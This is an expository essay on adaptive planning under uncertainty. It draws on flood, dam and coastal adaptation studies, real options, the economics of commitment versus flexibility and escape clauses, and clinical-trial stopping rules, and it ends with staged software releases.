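To apply robust decision making, the researchers first simulated 5,000 futures in which nobody took any action. Damage exceeded €50 billion in 972 of them, and 91% of those combined severe climate change with some urban growth. The researchers then tried five measures, kept the two most promising, looked for the futures in which these still failed, and strengthened the plan. After three rounds, they had an adaptive plan in which the authorities raise the dikes to hold back a flood expected once in 500 years, and raise them again to a once-in-1,000-years standard if a signpost indicates severe climate change.

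That signpost is the number of days on which the river runs low, averaged over 30 years. Earlier work on the Rhine had found it to be one of the best indicators of climate change, so even people who are mainly worried about floods may do better to track low flows.

For the pathways, a computer program searched for good sequences of up to three measures, each with rules for moving to the next measure, such as acting if a large flood had occurred in the previous five years. It tested 1,000 pathways in 200 futures each and kept 11. No other pathway it tested did better than any of these on one criterion without doing worse on another. On the resulting map, a first round of dike raising is enough for 50 to 75 years, depending on the climate, while a small or medium widening of the river is enough for only a few years.

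The two analyses had only one solution in common, raising the dikes to the once-in-1,000-years standard. But when Kwakkel and colleagues scored the robust plan on the criteria used for the 11 pathways, it was comparable to them, neither better than all of them nor clearly worse than any.

The methods have been described as complementary because each supplies something the other needs. Robust decision making identifies the conditions in which a plan fails, so planners know what to watch. The pathway search needs its signposts and rules at the start, but it examined 1,000 sequences, while the robust analysis examined 14 plans.

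Some of the difference between the plans comes from the analysts' inputs. The pathway rules trigger action only after a flood, whereas the low-flow signpost can prompt action before one, but a planner could include that signpost in the pathway search too. Kwakkel and colleagues also acknowledge that the robust analysis depends on which plans the analyst chooses to improve. They defined failure as €50 billion of damage in the first round, because the €10 billion threshold they used afterward would have produced too many failures for the program to describe clearly. In a real project, residents and officials would decide what counts as failure, and they might not accept a figure chosen to suit the software.

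### Learning about rainfall in Mombasa

A signpost is useful only if it will distinguish the possible futures early enough to act on. *Learning about climate change uncertainty enables flexible water infrastructure planning* (Fletcher, Lickley and Strzepek, 2019) accounts for this in comparing designs for a dam near Mombasa, Kenya. Climate models consistently project warming in the region but differ on whether rainfall will increase or decrease. The city could build a small dam for $76.5 million, a large one with 50% more capacity for $99.2 million, or a small dam designed to be raised later.

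Fletcher and colleagues began with 21 climate-model runs. For each 20-year period up to 2100, they listed, in small steps, the changes in temperature and rainfall that planners might observe. For each possible change, they gave more weight to the models that matched it, which produced a new forecast for the next period. They used the probabilities from these forecasts in backward induction to work out when to build the dam and when to raise it. They then applied the resulting rule to 1,000 simulated futures.

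| Project | Discount rate | Usual first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Dam, lower water demand | 3% | Flexible dam, in 90% of futures |
| Dam, lower water demand | 0% | Large dam, in 80% of futures |
| Dam and desalination plant, higher demand | 0% | Flexible plant, in over 80% of futures |

The flexible design did much better than the alternative in the first row and worse in the second, although the climate, the dams and the gauges were the same. The large dam costs only 30% more than the small one, so a city that counts future money at full value may as well build it now. Discounting future costs makes a later expansion look cheaper. Building big saves less with desalination plants, so flexibility was worthwhile there even without discounting.

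The city used its option to expand in no more than 10% of the simulations. Most of the benefit therefore came from capacity it never had to buy. A later council could easily conclude from the unused design that its predecessors had wasted their money.

More observations didn't always make the planners more certain about the water shortages they were planning for. In one simulated future with slightly falling rainfall, rainfall forecasts became more precise over the century, but shortage forecasts became less precise. Shortages grow disproportionately once the river runs low, so even a little remaining uncertainty about rainfall makes the water supply much harder to predict.

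Fletcher (2018), in *Learning and Flexibility for Water Supply Infrastructure Planning under Diverse Uncertainties*, reports that flexible planning reduced expected costs by 9 to 28% in three cases (Mombasa, Melbourne and Riyadh). The results varied with the discount rate, the savings from building at a larger scale, random variation that observation can't remove, and how much people value a reliable supply, so an authority can't simply apply a figure from this range to its own wall.

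### The order of two projects in New York

The Mombasa study is about whether to keep one project expandable. When a pathway involves two different projects, the planner also has to choose their order. In *Optimal dynamic climate adaptation pathways*, Truong, Malavasi and colleagues (2024) value each order for two projects in New York City. One is a system of storm barriers and dikes, which costs about $16 billion including maintenance and lets the city withstand water a metre higher. The other is flood-proofing buildings in the most exposed areas, which costs $246 million and prevents 30% of the damage from the lowest 61 centimetres of flooding.

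In the main calculation, waiting and then building the barrier is worth $10.69 billion, while flood-proofing now and adding the barrier later is worth $10.38 billion. Flood-proofing is cheap, pays for itself immediately and leaves the larger decision open, but it is no longer worth its cost once the barrier is built. Building both projects at once would be worth only $8.42 billion, so the timing of the projects matters far more than their order.

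The better order depends on how fast the sea is assumed to rise. The values below are in billions of dollars.

| Average rise per year | Flood-proofing first | Barrier first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 3 mm | 1.95 | 1.92 |
| 6 mm | 10.38 | 10.69 |
| 9 mm | 29.77 | 31.02 |
| 12 mm | 55.48 | 57.52 |

A planner who won't assign probabilities to these rates can still use the table. Choosing the barrier first loses at most $0.05 billion in any row, while flood-proofing first can lose $2.04 billion, so Savage's rule favours the barrier. A Bayesian would agree unless they put nearly all the probability on the first two rows.

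Truong and colleagues' method still relies on judgement to choose inputs such as the discount rate, although they present it as an objective alternative to pathways that planners choose by judgement. The better pathway is worth $338 billion at a discount rate of 2%, but less than $1 billion at 6%.

The formulas also affect the comparison. When the barrier is built second, they leave out the benefit of stopping the lowest 61 centimetres of flooding, as though flood-proofing had already prevented all of that damage instead of 30% of it. However, they count the barrier as stopping higher floods than it would if built first. The two orders differ by only 3%, so it would not take many choices of this kind to erase the gap.

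The model also simplifies waiting in two ways. The sea rises at a known average rate with random variation, so the city learns how high the water is but never has to work out how fast it is rising. And the barrier protects the city as soon as it is paid for, whereas the flood authority's council needs ten years to raise a wall. If the council followed a model that left out this delay, it would wait too long to start building.

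### A hundred-year plan for Hawke's Bay

The people choosing a pathway in a real project may have one evening a month to do it. Three councils in Hawke's Bay, New Zealand, set out together to plan for coastal erosion and flooding up to 2120. Lawrence, Bell and Stroombergen (2019) advised on the work and describe it in *A Hybrid Process to Address Uncertainty and Changing Climate Risk*. Two panels of residents, Māori groups and other local interests each met for 12 monthly workshops. They started with 18 possible actions and ended with up to six sequences of actions for each stretch of coast, covering the first 20 years, the next 30 and the last 50.

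The multicriteria analysis scored each sequence from 1 to 5 on criteria such as erosion risk, effects on nature, and the ability to adapt, and then weighted the scores. A real options analysis added up the discounted cost of building and maintaining each sequence, plus the damage from floods too large for the defences. At Te Awanga, the winning sequence was to keep replenishing the beach and building structures to hold it in place. It scored 62 points and cost NZ$16.8 million including damage. A sequence ending in managed retreat, in which people gradually leave the shore, scored 50 and cost NZ$24.2 million.

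The economists then tested 28 more sequences for Te Awanga. One of them, moving the defended line inland, cost NZ$14.9 million, less than any of the six the panel had scored. The panels looked at four of the new sequences and rejected them as unsuitable or too similar to the others. They may well have been right about local conditions, but the cheapest sequence never received a score, so nobody could compare it with the winner on the same terms.

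Combining the three methods lost some of what each was meant to contribute. The panels were new to pathways and had little time, so the organisers simplified the process. For flooding, they used a single scenario of sea-level rise, half a metre by 2065 and a metre by 2120. That made it hard to ask how long each defence would last if the sea rose faster. For some sequences, the economists approximated a different rate of rise by scheduling defences earlier or later, and a faster rise by assuming more damage from floods too large for the defences.

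The panels also recommended one fixed sequence of actions for each place, although the timing could change. Lawrence and colleagues say this isn't a pathway in the intended sense, because a pathway keeps other routes available for when an action stops working. Having only one sequence also hindered the real options analysis, which is supposed to compare the value of delay on different routes. And the panels left the triggers to a later stage, so they were choosing what to do in 2050 without having agreed on which conditions should lead a council to do it sooner.

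Costs entered late as well. The organisers left them out of the scoring for what Lawrence and colleagues call good reasons, but this encouraged people to think that engineers could always protect the coast. The advisers first gave sea walls the lowest mark for responding to an uncertain climate, then raised it by one point after talking to a panel. To keep the comparison fair, they then had to raise the marks of more flexible options in some places.

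### Whether an option needs a probability

Real options analysis normally averages results over possible futures. In *Is real options analysis fit for purpose in supporting climate adaptation planning*, Kwakkel (2020) argues that this makes it unsuitable for climate adaptation plans, because he considers the probabilities meaningless over such long horizons. He adds that the average may not match the result in any single future, and that an option's value depends on the plan it is compared with.

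The last point is the most useful to someone reading a consultant's report. The flood authority's low wall has an expected cost of 98 if the council can raise it and 140 if nobody can, so the option to raise it appears to be worth 42. But the high wall costs 100, so the low wall with the option saves only 2 by comparison. An authority that can build either wall should use the figure of 2. The complaint about averages is weaker, since it applies equally to insurance premiums, which insurers still need to calculate.

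Wreford, Dittrich and van der Pol (2020), in *The added value of real options analysis for climate change adaptation*, defend a version of real options analysis that values flexibility separately in each scenario, without combining the results into one expected value. Stroombergen and Lawrence (2022), in *A novel illustration of real options analysis to address the problem*, address the same concern about probabilities using two New Zealand decisions, a flood plan and a coastal strategy. They conclude that the method suits cases with both an immediate threat and deep uncertainty, and that planners can use it alongside pathways even when retreat is an option.

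Planners can also look for a break-even probability, as the flood authority did for its walls, and the Mombasa results allow a rough estimate. The flexible dam costs $4 million more than the best choice in a dry climate, its worst result in the three climates tested, while the large dam costs $19 million more than the best choice in a wet climate. If these were the only two climates, the large dam would be better on average only if the chance of a dry one were above about 80%. This threshold depends on the 3% discount rate, so anyone who rejects that rate would have to recalculate it.

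### Signals that arrive late

Guthrie (2023), in *Simplified real options analysis for climate change adaptation*, expects uncertainty about the size of climate change to remain high for many decades. Communities may spend too much if climate change turns out mild, and adapt too slowly if it turns out severe. They can therefore seldom wait for a clear signal of how severe it will be, and their plans have to allow for the ways a signal can be late.

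Averaging is one of them. Suppose the flood authority copied the Rhine signpost and used a 30-year average of sea level, with its trigger still at 12 centimetres. If the sea rises by 8 millimetres a year, it passes 12 centimetres in year 15, but the average doesn't reach that level until year 30, when the low wall fails. A 10-year average reaches it in year 20, the last year the council can start work. Lowering the trigger to allow for the delay works if the sea rises steadily, but if the rise speeds up, the average falls further behind.

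A trigger based on sea level can also leave too little time to act if the sea rises quickly. Curran, Wreford and Logan (2023), in *Decision-making in our uncertain world*, a guide for New Zealand planners, give the example of a coast that can't tolerate a rise of 0.8 metres. Planning begins at 0.2 metres, and a decision is due at 0.5. At 10 millimetres a year, the remaining 0.3 metres take 30 years. At 20 millimetres a year they take 15, which may be too short to move a neighbourhood. Curran and colleagues suggest using the worst-case climate scenario to convert the time needed to act into a trigger sea level. This gives more warning but also causes more false alarms.

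Reviews add a further delay if nobody reads the gauges between them. The Hawke's Bay plan has a nominal monitoring period of ten years, or less if conditions change. If the sea passed the trigger just after a ten-year review, a council that checked the sea level only at reviews would find out almost ten years late. That delay would use up all the time needed to raise the low wall.

The flood plan for the city centre on New Zealand's Hutt River tries to avoid this. According to Curran and colleagues, the councils there compared six pathways, ruled out one option as too expensive in the short term and put two others to the public. They chose one, with a review after ten years or when a signal or trigger is reached, whichever comes first. The possible triggers include a fall in the level of protection, heavier rainfall, and residents becoming less able to cope with repeated floods. Rainfall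 is easy to measure, but people could argue for years about whether residents are coping. Without an agreed test for that trigger, the fixed date may be the only thing that forces a review.

Even a timely signal doesn't guarantee a decision. Curran and colleagues warn that planners currently have no way to make later decision-makers follow an adaptive plan. Existing law also doesn't support plans without specified actions and end points, which can make them hard to fund. A council could reach its trigger in good time, hold the review and find it has no money for any of the options on the map.

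Guthrie (2022), in *Optimal Adaptation to Uncertain Climate Change*, finds that the best time to invest depends on what people believe about the climate, how quickly those beliefs are likely to change, and the state of the economy. But a simpler timing rule achieves most of the net benefit. If that holds for the flood authority, it should worry less about finding the exact trigger than about missing a fast rise.

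### Futures that the model leaves out

The Rhine, Mombasa and New York studies all test each plan in futures produced by the same model that helped to design it. In Mombasa, for example, the planners learn which climate models to trust, and the simulated climate then changes only in ways those models allow. Fletcher and colleagues used only a high-emissions scenario and assumed that the set of climate models would never change. They note that someone repeating the analysis in 40 years, with a wider range of models, might see larger shifts in the forecasts.

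The flood authority's tree, which contains only a slow rise and a fast one, shows how much this can matter. Suppose the sea can also rise slowly for 20 years and then speed up, causing the same damage of 200 behind a low wall. Because the rise is still slow in year 20, the gauges read "slow" 80% of the time, and when they do, the council leaves the wall alone. In this future, the low wall costs 230 on average, against 100 for the high wall. The low wall is better by only 2 on the futures already in the tree, so a 1.5% chance that the rise speeds up late is enough to cancel its advantage.

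Running the original model 10,000 times would never reveal this, because every run would have a constant rate. A modeller who let the rate change would find it quickly. The loss also shrinks if the council keeps watching after year 20 and can still raise the wall in time. The tree includes neither that opportunity nor the danger.

Larger savings are less fragile. With perfect gauges and no late speed-up, the low wall would be better by 20 on the listed futures. The chance of a late speed-up would have to reach about 11% to cancel that advantage. In that case even perfect gauges would read "slow" every time, because they measure only what the sea has done so far, and the low wall would cost 260.

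Analysts could test for this problem by designing a plan with some of their futures and judging it on others. In Mombasa, they could leave out one of the climate models, work out the building rule from the rest, and see how the dam performs if the omitted model is right. Fletcher and colleagues report that statisticians have checked the method for weighting the models in a similar way. Doing the same for the dams would show how much of the saving remains when planners have learned from the wrong models, though it wouldn't cover a climate that none of the 21 runs produces.

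## When a plan should bind those who will revise it

All comparisons of the two walls assume that the council in year 20 will do what the plan prescribes. If the gauges read "fast" and the council leaves the wall alone, it may have learned about the water in the gravel, or it may simply prefer to spend the 50 on something else before an election. New information is a reason to revise the plan, but the risk that the council's incentives will change is a reason for the authority to bind it beforehand. Outsiders can't easily tell why the council departed from the plan, because a council that wants the money will usually claim that circumstances have changed.

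### How incentives change without any news

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that a single person can abandon a good plan without learning anything new. Suppose the authority counts present costs in full and all later costs at 30%. Today, the 50 for raising the wall and the flood damage are both future costs, so both count at 30%, and raising the wall after a "fast" reading looks worthwhile. In year 20 the 50 is a present cost and counts in full, while the expected damage after "fast", about 145, counts as only 44. Since 44 is less than 50, the authority decides not to raise the wall. Strotz found that people avoid such reversals only if they discount the future at a constant rate.

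Someone who foresees the reversal can either bind herself or choose the best plan she will actually carry out. Without binding, the authority should build the high wall for 100, because a low wall that nobody raises costs 140. Binding the council would restore the low wall's expected cost of 98, so binding is worth only 2. Binding is worth nothing if the council counts at least 34% of the damage, because the council will then raise the wall anyway.

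The remaining possibility is Edward McClennen's advice to keep to the original plan, which he called resolute choice. A resolute person gets the benefit of binding herself without needing anything to force her to keep to the plan, and McClennen argued that she therefore does better by her own standards than someone who always reconsiders. His critics reply that once she has the benefit, she would do better still by dropping the plan. Resolute choice is also little help to a town whose later councillors never made the resolution. Even if they did make it, it covers only the events that the plan allowed for, and a council looking for an excuse can easily persuade itself that something unforeseen has happened.

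Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that the problem can arise even for a government with steady preferences and good intentions. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would rather nobody built houses. If people believed the government would never pay for flood defences, they would stay away. But they know that once houses are there, the government's best choice is to defend them, so they build. Backward induction leads to this outcome because it selects the best decision at each point, including after the houses are built. A law against building on the plain avoids the problem.

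Their argument became best known as applied to central banks, which may promise low inflation and then be tempted to stimulate the economy. Canetg, in *Strategic Deviations in Optimal Monetary Policy*, describes a shorter-lived temptation. When a jump in costs pushes up prices, the bank does best to spread the effects on inflation and output over time. To do so, it must commit to a future policy that it may later want to abandon.

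### A product release

A company will decide next year whether to release a product. The release would bring a gain of 10 and a harm of either 5 or 15, with equal probability. The company will know the size of the harm before it decides, but the person deciding will count only half of it, perhaps because much of it falls on people who aren't customers.

To that person, the release is worth 7.5 if the harm is 5 and 2.5 if the harm is 15, so the company always releases. When the harm is counted in full, releasing gains 5 half the time and loses 5 half the time. Leaving the company free to choose therefore has an expected value of 0, the same as a ban. Releasing only when the harm is 5 would have an expected value of 2.5.

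Suppose a test can tell outsiders which harm to expect, and is right 80% of the time in either case. A rule that permits release only after a pass lets through 80% of the good releases and 20% of the bad ones:

0.5 × 0.8 × 5 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 5 = 1.5

If the test is right with probability q, the rule is worth 2.5(2q − 1), which is 0 when q is 50% and the test is no better than a coin toss. The threshold is as low as 50% only because the two harms are equally likely. If the chance of the smaller harm were 70%, letting the company release freely would be worth 2, and the rule would be better only if the test were right more than 70% of the time. If the chance were 30%, a ban would be better than free release, and the test would again have to be right more than 70% of the time for the rule to beat the ban. At even odds, a test that costs 1 also has to be right more than 70% of the time to be worth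 running.

The rule also works only if someone outside the company verifies the result. If the company can report any failure as a pass, it always will, and the rule's value returns to 0. If it gets away with this for a fraction m of the failures, the rule is worth 1.5(1 − m). Cutting m from 40% to 20% through better checking adds 0.3, as much as raising the accuracy of a fully verified test from 80% to 86%.

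### When outsiders can't check

In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) study what to do when only the person deciding has the relevant information. They consider someone who wants to save, knows she will be tempted to spend, and will learn later how badly she needs money. If an outsider could verify that need, a contract could tie her spending to it and remove the temptation entirely. Otherwise, she has to decide beforehand which choices to rule out, knowing that she will use the remaining ones partly for good reasons and partly for bad.

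The best arrangement is often to require a minimum level of savings and leave the saver free to choose above it. She can then still respond to modest needs. If she wants to spend more than even the greatest possible need would justify, temptation must be part of the reason, so she loses nothing by being stopped. Amador and colleagues find that the limit should take effect at a somewhat lower level of spending than that.

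The same reasoning supports a cap on how many users the company may release its product to. Suppose the right number is anywhere from 0 to 100,000, with every number equally likely. The company knows the right number but always wants 20,000 more. Let the loss be the square of the error, measured in thousands. If the company chooses freely, the loss is 400. If the number is fixed at 50,000, the average loss is 833. The best cap is 80,000, which reduces the average loss to 293. The company wants to exceed this cap whenever the right number is above 60,000, and the average right number in those cases is 80,000.

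A more biased company should get a lower cap. If it always wanted 50,000 more users than it should have, the best cap would be 50,000, and it would have no discretion because it would always reach the cap. Amador and colleagues likewise find that a savings minimum should be higher when temptation is stronger.

Amador and colleagues show that a simple limit is best only if greater needs don't become rare too quickly. For someone who gives the future half the weight of the present, the condition is that, over the range where she is free to choose, a 1% increase in need lowers its probability density by no more than about 3%. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of their other results. The best arrangement can include "money burning", in which a person must waste some money to get certain options, and this can apply even to those with the greatest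 need.

### Escape clauses that cost something

A charge can help with the original release decision, but a cap can't, because the company either releases the product or doesn't. Suppose a rule forbids the release but lets the company override it by paying 3. The release is worth 7.5 to the company if the harm is 5 and 2.5 if the harm is 15, so the company overrides the rule only when the harm is small, and no outsider has to verify anything.

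| Arrangement | Expected value |
|---|---|
| The company decides freely | 0 |
| Ban | 0 |
| Release after a verified pass, with a test that is right 80% of the time | 1.5 |
| Release after the company wastes 3 | 1 |
| Release after the company pays 3 to the public | 2.5 |

A payment to the public moves money without destroying it, so the rule achieves the full 2.5. If the charge is pointless paperwork, the town or the company loses 3 on every good release. Even so, a wasteful charge can be better than freedom or a ban. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties*, use this idea to explain why savings accounts charge for early withdrawal. Savers with an urgent need pay the penalty, which discourages the others.

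The charge has to be between 2.5 and 7.5. Below that range the company always pays and releases, and above it the company never does. To set the charge, outsiders need to know roughly how much the company cares about the harm. If the company ignored the harm, the release would be worth 10 to it in both cases, and no charge could stop the bad releases without also stopping the good ones.

In 1992 Susanne Lohmann modeled a central bank that the government can override at a cost. The government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. This keeps inflation low, but the banker then does too little to protect output when the economy suffers a shock. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker at a cost to itself. Dismissal isn't worth the cost after a small shock, but it would be after an extreme one, so the banker then adopts a policy the government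 will accept. An escape clause can therefore work as a threat, and counting how often it is used may understate its effect.

In later work, Lohmann argues that the penalty for overriding a commitment comes largely from audiences who notice the breach. She places this view between models in which the penalty for overriding a monetary institution is prohibitive and models in which there is none. A public promise with no formal penalty can therefore bind a company, but only if people are watching and care whether the company keeps it.

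An escape clause can also undermine the commitment. If investors expect a government to use one and devalue its currency, they demand higher interest rates. Those rates make it more expensive to defend the currency, so the government may have to devalue because investors expected it to.

Outsiders may be able to verify the information at some expense. Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, find that if an audit is cheap enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause that triggers the audit. The company could release to as many as 80,000 users without asking, or request an audit and release to the number the audit supports. If the right number is 95,000, it will request an audit, because the cap is well below that. If the right number is 70,000, it won't, because an audit would lower its limit to 70,000. The company therefore requests audits in the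 cases where the cap does the most harm. If audits are more expensive, it may be better to audit only intermediate requests.

### How many revisions to allow

Even when everyone shares the same goals, a plan that can change at any time makes it hard for others to prepare. In *Balancing adaptability and predictability*, Wang, Estes and Richard (2026) therefore limit the number of revisions. The planner begins with a fixed list of the main decisions for every period and may replace the remaining decisions at most K times as events unfold. Smaller operating decisions are exempt from this limit. Any change to the list counts as a revision, so raising the flood authority's wall after a "fast" reading would use one, even though the contingent plan already included that step.

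They tested this on the American practice of holding flights on the ground when bad weather reduces the capacity of the destination airport. Airlines find frequent changes to the holding times hard to manage. The 62 test cases used real flight schedules for San Francisco, Newark and Chicago O'Hare, with simulated changes in the weather. The planner could revise the plan once, either at a time fixed in advance or when events warranted it.

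Letting events determine when to make the single revision reduced the cost of delays by 6.38% on average compared with the best fixed date. Unlimited revisions would have improved on this by only a further 2.35% on average, and in 19 cases they would have made no improvement. In the worst case, the loss from having only one revision was 16.4%. In a smaller set of tests, one event-timed revision almost always did better than two on fixed dates. The differences grew when the weather was more likely to worsen and nearly vanished when bad weather reduced capacity a little less. Wang and colleagues also prove that limiting revisions can cause arbitrarily large losses in some production problems, so the airport results don't guarantee that one revision is enough elsewhere.

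In *Optimizing Flexibility and Commitments*, Bayraktar, Bodur and colleagues (2026) ask a similar question about car factories whose workstations can be rearranged. They simulated monthly and quarterly demand based on German vehicle registrations, and each range below covers the results for both.

| Demand | Share of the gap between no revision and full freedom closed by one revision | Extra cost with three revisions instead of full freedom | Saving from event-dependent dates |
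|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variation | 61–77% | 0.23–0.58% | 0.65–0.71% |
| Occasional local shocks | 60–64% | 1.55–2.20% | 0.40–0.59% |
| Lasting shifts towards electric or combustion cars | 76–78% | 0.21–0.28% | 2.45–2.58% |

The last column comes from a separate comparison in which revisions are not capped but lose the factory money. The factory gets a discount for committing early, at a base rate of 3% for each period of commitment, and loses it when it revises. Fixed dates do nearly as well as event-dependent ones when demand varies similarly in every future. Event-dependent dates gain more when demand settles into a new pattern in some futures but remains unsettled in others.

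Revisions on a fixed calendar can also come too late. In one test with lasting shifts, half the simulated futures entered the new pattern in month 2, but the first quarterly revision came in month 4. Quarterly revisions were no better than none, while monthly revisions reduced costs by 2.52%.

These studies assume that whoever revises the plan shares the planner's aims. A limit on the number of revisions makes a plan more predictable, but gives little protection against a biased reviser. The company in the release example needs only one revision to release a harmful product, so the limit has to come with conditions on how the company may revise the plan.

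### The terms of a revision

A plan should first specify what may change and when. If the company can lower the test's pass mark after seeing the result, it will always release the product, and the rule is worth 0 again. But the company still needs a way to correct a bad test, so the plan could let it change the pass mark only for later products. Likewise, a council could be allowed to replace a faulty gauge at any time, but not to raise the trigger level in the year the sea reaches it.

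The evidence for a revision should be verifiable by outsiders and bear on whether the original decision was right. A useful check is whether the planners would have wanted an exception if they had known the new fact. Suppose a company has committed to holding back a product that could cause harm until it passes a test, and a rival releases the same product first. If the full harm will now occur whatever the company does, holding back would prevent nothing, and the planners would probably have allowed the release. If the rival has only taken some of the company's customers, the company is under more pressure but can still prevent the harm. An escape clause that depends on competitors' conduct, like the one in the AI developer Anthropic's safety policy, has to distinguish these cases. The plan should also set the number of test attempts in advance, or the company could keep testing until the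 product passed.

The person who decides doesn't have to be perfectly impartial. With the 80% test, the expected harm is 7 after a pass and 13 after a failure, against a gain of 10. A reviewer who counts between 77% and 143% of the harm will permit the release after a pass and refuse it after a failure. The company's manager, who counts 50%, would permit it in both cases, while a reviewer drawn from the people at risk might count 200% and refuse it in both. Appointing someone in the 77% to 143% range is easier than finding someone with no interest in the outcome, but the company must not be able to easily dismiss a reviewer for refusing.

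Notice gives outsiders time to examine the evidence and gives everyone affected time to prepare. Bayraktar and colleagues provide a short notice period by requiring the planner to authorise each revision one period before it can take effect. Suppose notice delays every release and reduces its gain by 1. The company releases half the time under the test rule, so the rule's value falls from 1.5 to 1. Notice is then worthwhile only if the extra scrutiny raises the accuracy of the decision from 80% to at least 90%, or brings some other benefit of the same size. A decision to stop a release should usually take effect at once, because waiting could let the harm happen. The company can give notice before it resumes the release.

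The penalty for revising a plan should be large enough to discourage weak claims but not strong ones, and it should fall on those who make the decision. A fine that a company's shareholders pay years later may not deter the manager who needs a release this quarter. Publishing each use of an escape clause, with the reasons, is an easy way to add a penalty if customers or regulators will react. Halac and Yared, writing about rules for government budgets, point out that a constitution can't specify a policy for every shock, so some discretion may be best. A heavy penalty for every departure would remove that discretion, and it can also discourage strong promises in the first place. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, argue that a key reason governments avoid strong commitments is the damage they would suffer from breaking them. A company that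 expects a heavy penalty for any revision may promise only what it was going to do anyway.

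## How to design stages that learn

Medical researchers have been writing rules for revision into their plans for decades. In a clinical trial, they typically assign patients at random to one of two treatments, and the results arrive over months or years. They may stop too soon because of a lucky run if they look early, but waiting for the last result may mean giving people the worse treatment long after the evidence against it is strong. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) reports a survey of 40 cancer trials. In 33 of them, researchers were analysing results while the trial was still running, but most had no agreed rule for stopping.

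### Why repeated looks mislead

Researchers usually call a difference between two treatments significant at the 5% level if a gap that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when the treatments are equally good. That assumes they test only once. If they test at 5% every time and stop at the first significant result, they will wrongly declare a difference 8% of the time with two looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten, according to Pocock's figures. Peter Armitage and two colleagues had published the basic calculations in 1969. The rate for five looks is lower than the 23% that five unrelated tests would give, because each look includes the data from earlier ones and so the results tend to agree. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, gives 19% for five looks, but Pocock's table gives that figure for ten. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews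 with meta-analysis* gives 14% for five, as Pocock does.

Pocock's correction uses the same stricter level at every look. In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed limits that start extremely strict and then relax. Both methods keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

| Look | Pocock's limit | O'Brien–Fleming limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.58% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.58% | 0.84% |
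| 4 | 1.58% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.58% | 4.1% |

The O'Brien–Fleming limits in effect require the same total lead at every look. After a fifth of the patients, one treatment must already be as far ahead as it would need to be at the end, which almost never happens by luck. Trials therefore seldom stop at the first look, but the final test is nearly as easy to pass as it would be without the earlier looks.

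The choice between Pocock's limits and the O'Brien–Fleming limits can decide the result. Pocock describes a lymphoma trial in which tumours shrank in 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination and 23 of 67 on another. A gap that large would arise by chance about 3.9% of the time. With five looks at the data, this fails Pocock's limit, and he calls the result interesting but inconclusive. It would have just passed the O'Brien–Fleming limit. Researchers who choose the limits after seeing the data can therefore choose the result. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalyses a trial for another blood cancer. Pocock-type limits would have stopped that trial at the second look because the new treatment seemed unlikely to prove better, while O'Brien–Fleming-type limits would have let it continue.

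### Spending the error

Researchers can't always look on schedule, because patients may enrol slowly or a committee may be unable to meet. Gordon Lan and David DeMets dealt with this in 1983 by treating the 5% as a budget. Before the trial, the researchers choose a spending function, which gives the part of the budget they may have used by the time a share t of the information has arrived. One that produces limits close to Pocock's is:

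5% × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.72. The function starts at 0 and reaches 5% once all the information is collected. Researchers can have used 3.1% by the halfway point, compared with only 0.3% under a function that imitates the O'Brien–Fleming limits. The trial protocol *Effect of Helicobacter pylori eradication on remnant stomach neoplasms after curative gastrectomy* uses the O'Brien–Fleming type. The researchers will test at 0.3% after half the expected cases and at 4.9% at the end. If they looked after 60% of the cases instead, the function would allow 0.76%, and they would recalculate the final limit to keep the total at 5%.

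Researchers can change the number of looks during the trial if they specified the function beforehand, according to *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*. But the timing of the looks must not depend on the results, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* notes. A sponsor who sees a near miss and orders another look the following week violates this condition.

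Changing what a trial measures is riskier than changing when researchers check the results. *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* examines trials in which outside events force researchers to change the main outcome partway through. It reports that an uncorrected test gave false alarms up to about 6% of the time, while a corrected test stayed close to 2.5%.

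A Bayesian doesn't need a spending function to interpret the data, because Bayes' rule gives the same probability however often someone has looked at the data. This is a good argument if everyone trusts the starting probabilities, but people who don't still have reason to want an error limit that doesn't depend on them.

### The monitoring board

Someone has to see a trial's early results, but it usually shouldn't be the people treating the patients. Pocock warns that investigators who keep seeing interim results may change how they act, especially if one treatment seems slightly ahead. Trials therefore often give the results to an independent monitoring board. *A randomized control trial to compare mortality*, a study of blood transfusions for cancer patients in Uganda, had a board made up of a blood specialist, an expert in study methods and a statistician, none of whom was affiliated with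 the study.

*Efficacy of a needle-free blood collection device (PIVO Pro)* shows how a protocol can set out a trial board's choices in advance. The board examines the results after two-thirds of the planned recruitment. If the device has passed an O'Brien–Fleming-type limit, the trial can stop early for success. If it hasn't, the statisticians calculate the chance that it will succeed by the end, and the board considers stopping the trial if that chance is below 20%. If the board finds unreasonable harm at any review, it may also recommend a change or the suspension of either group. Otherwise it recommends that the trial continue. This is a contingent plan, but the board still has to judge what harm is unreasonable.

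Having a separate limit for harm matters for anyone borrowing these methods. The O'Brien–Fleming limits guard against falsely concluding that a treatment works. A board that applied them to harm would have to let a dangerous treatment continue until the evidence was overwhelming. A company releasing a product should usually accept a higher risk of a false alarm about harm than a trial accepts of a false claim of benefit, because the company can resume the release after a mistaken pause.

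### Staged software releases

Technology companies often release an update to a small group of users first, then to larger groups. Apple's App Store offers developers a fixed seven-day schedule for these releases, and Google's equivalent is more flexible. Companies can combine these stages with A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the others keep the old one. *An automated platform trial framework for A/B testing* applies the Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming limits to such tests.

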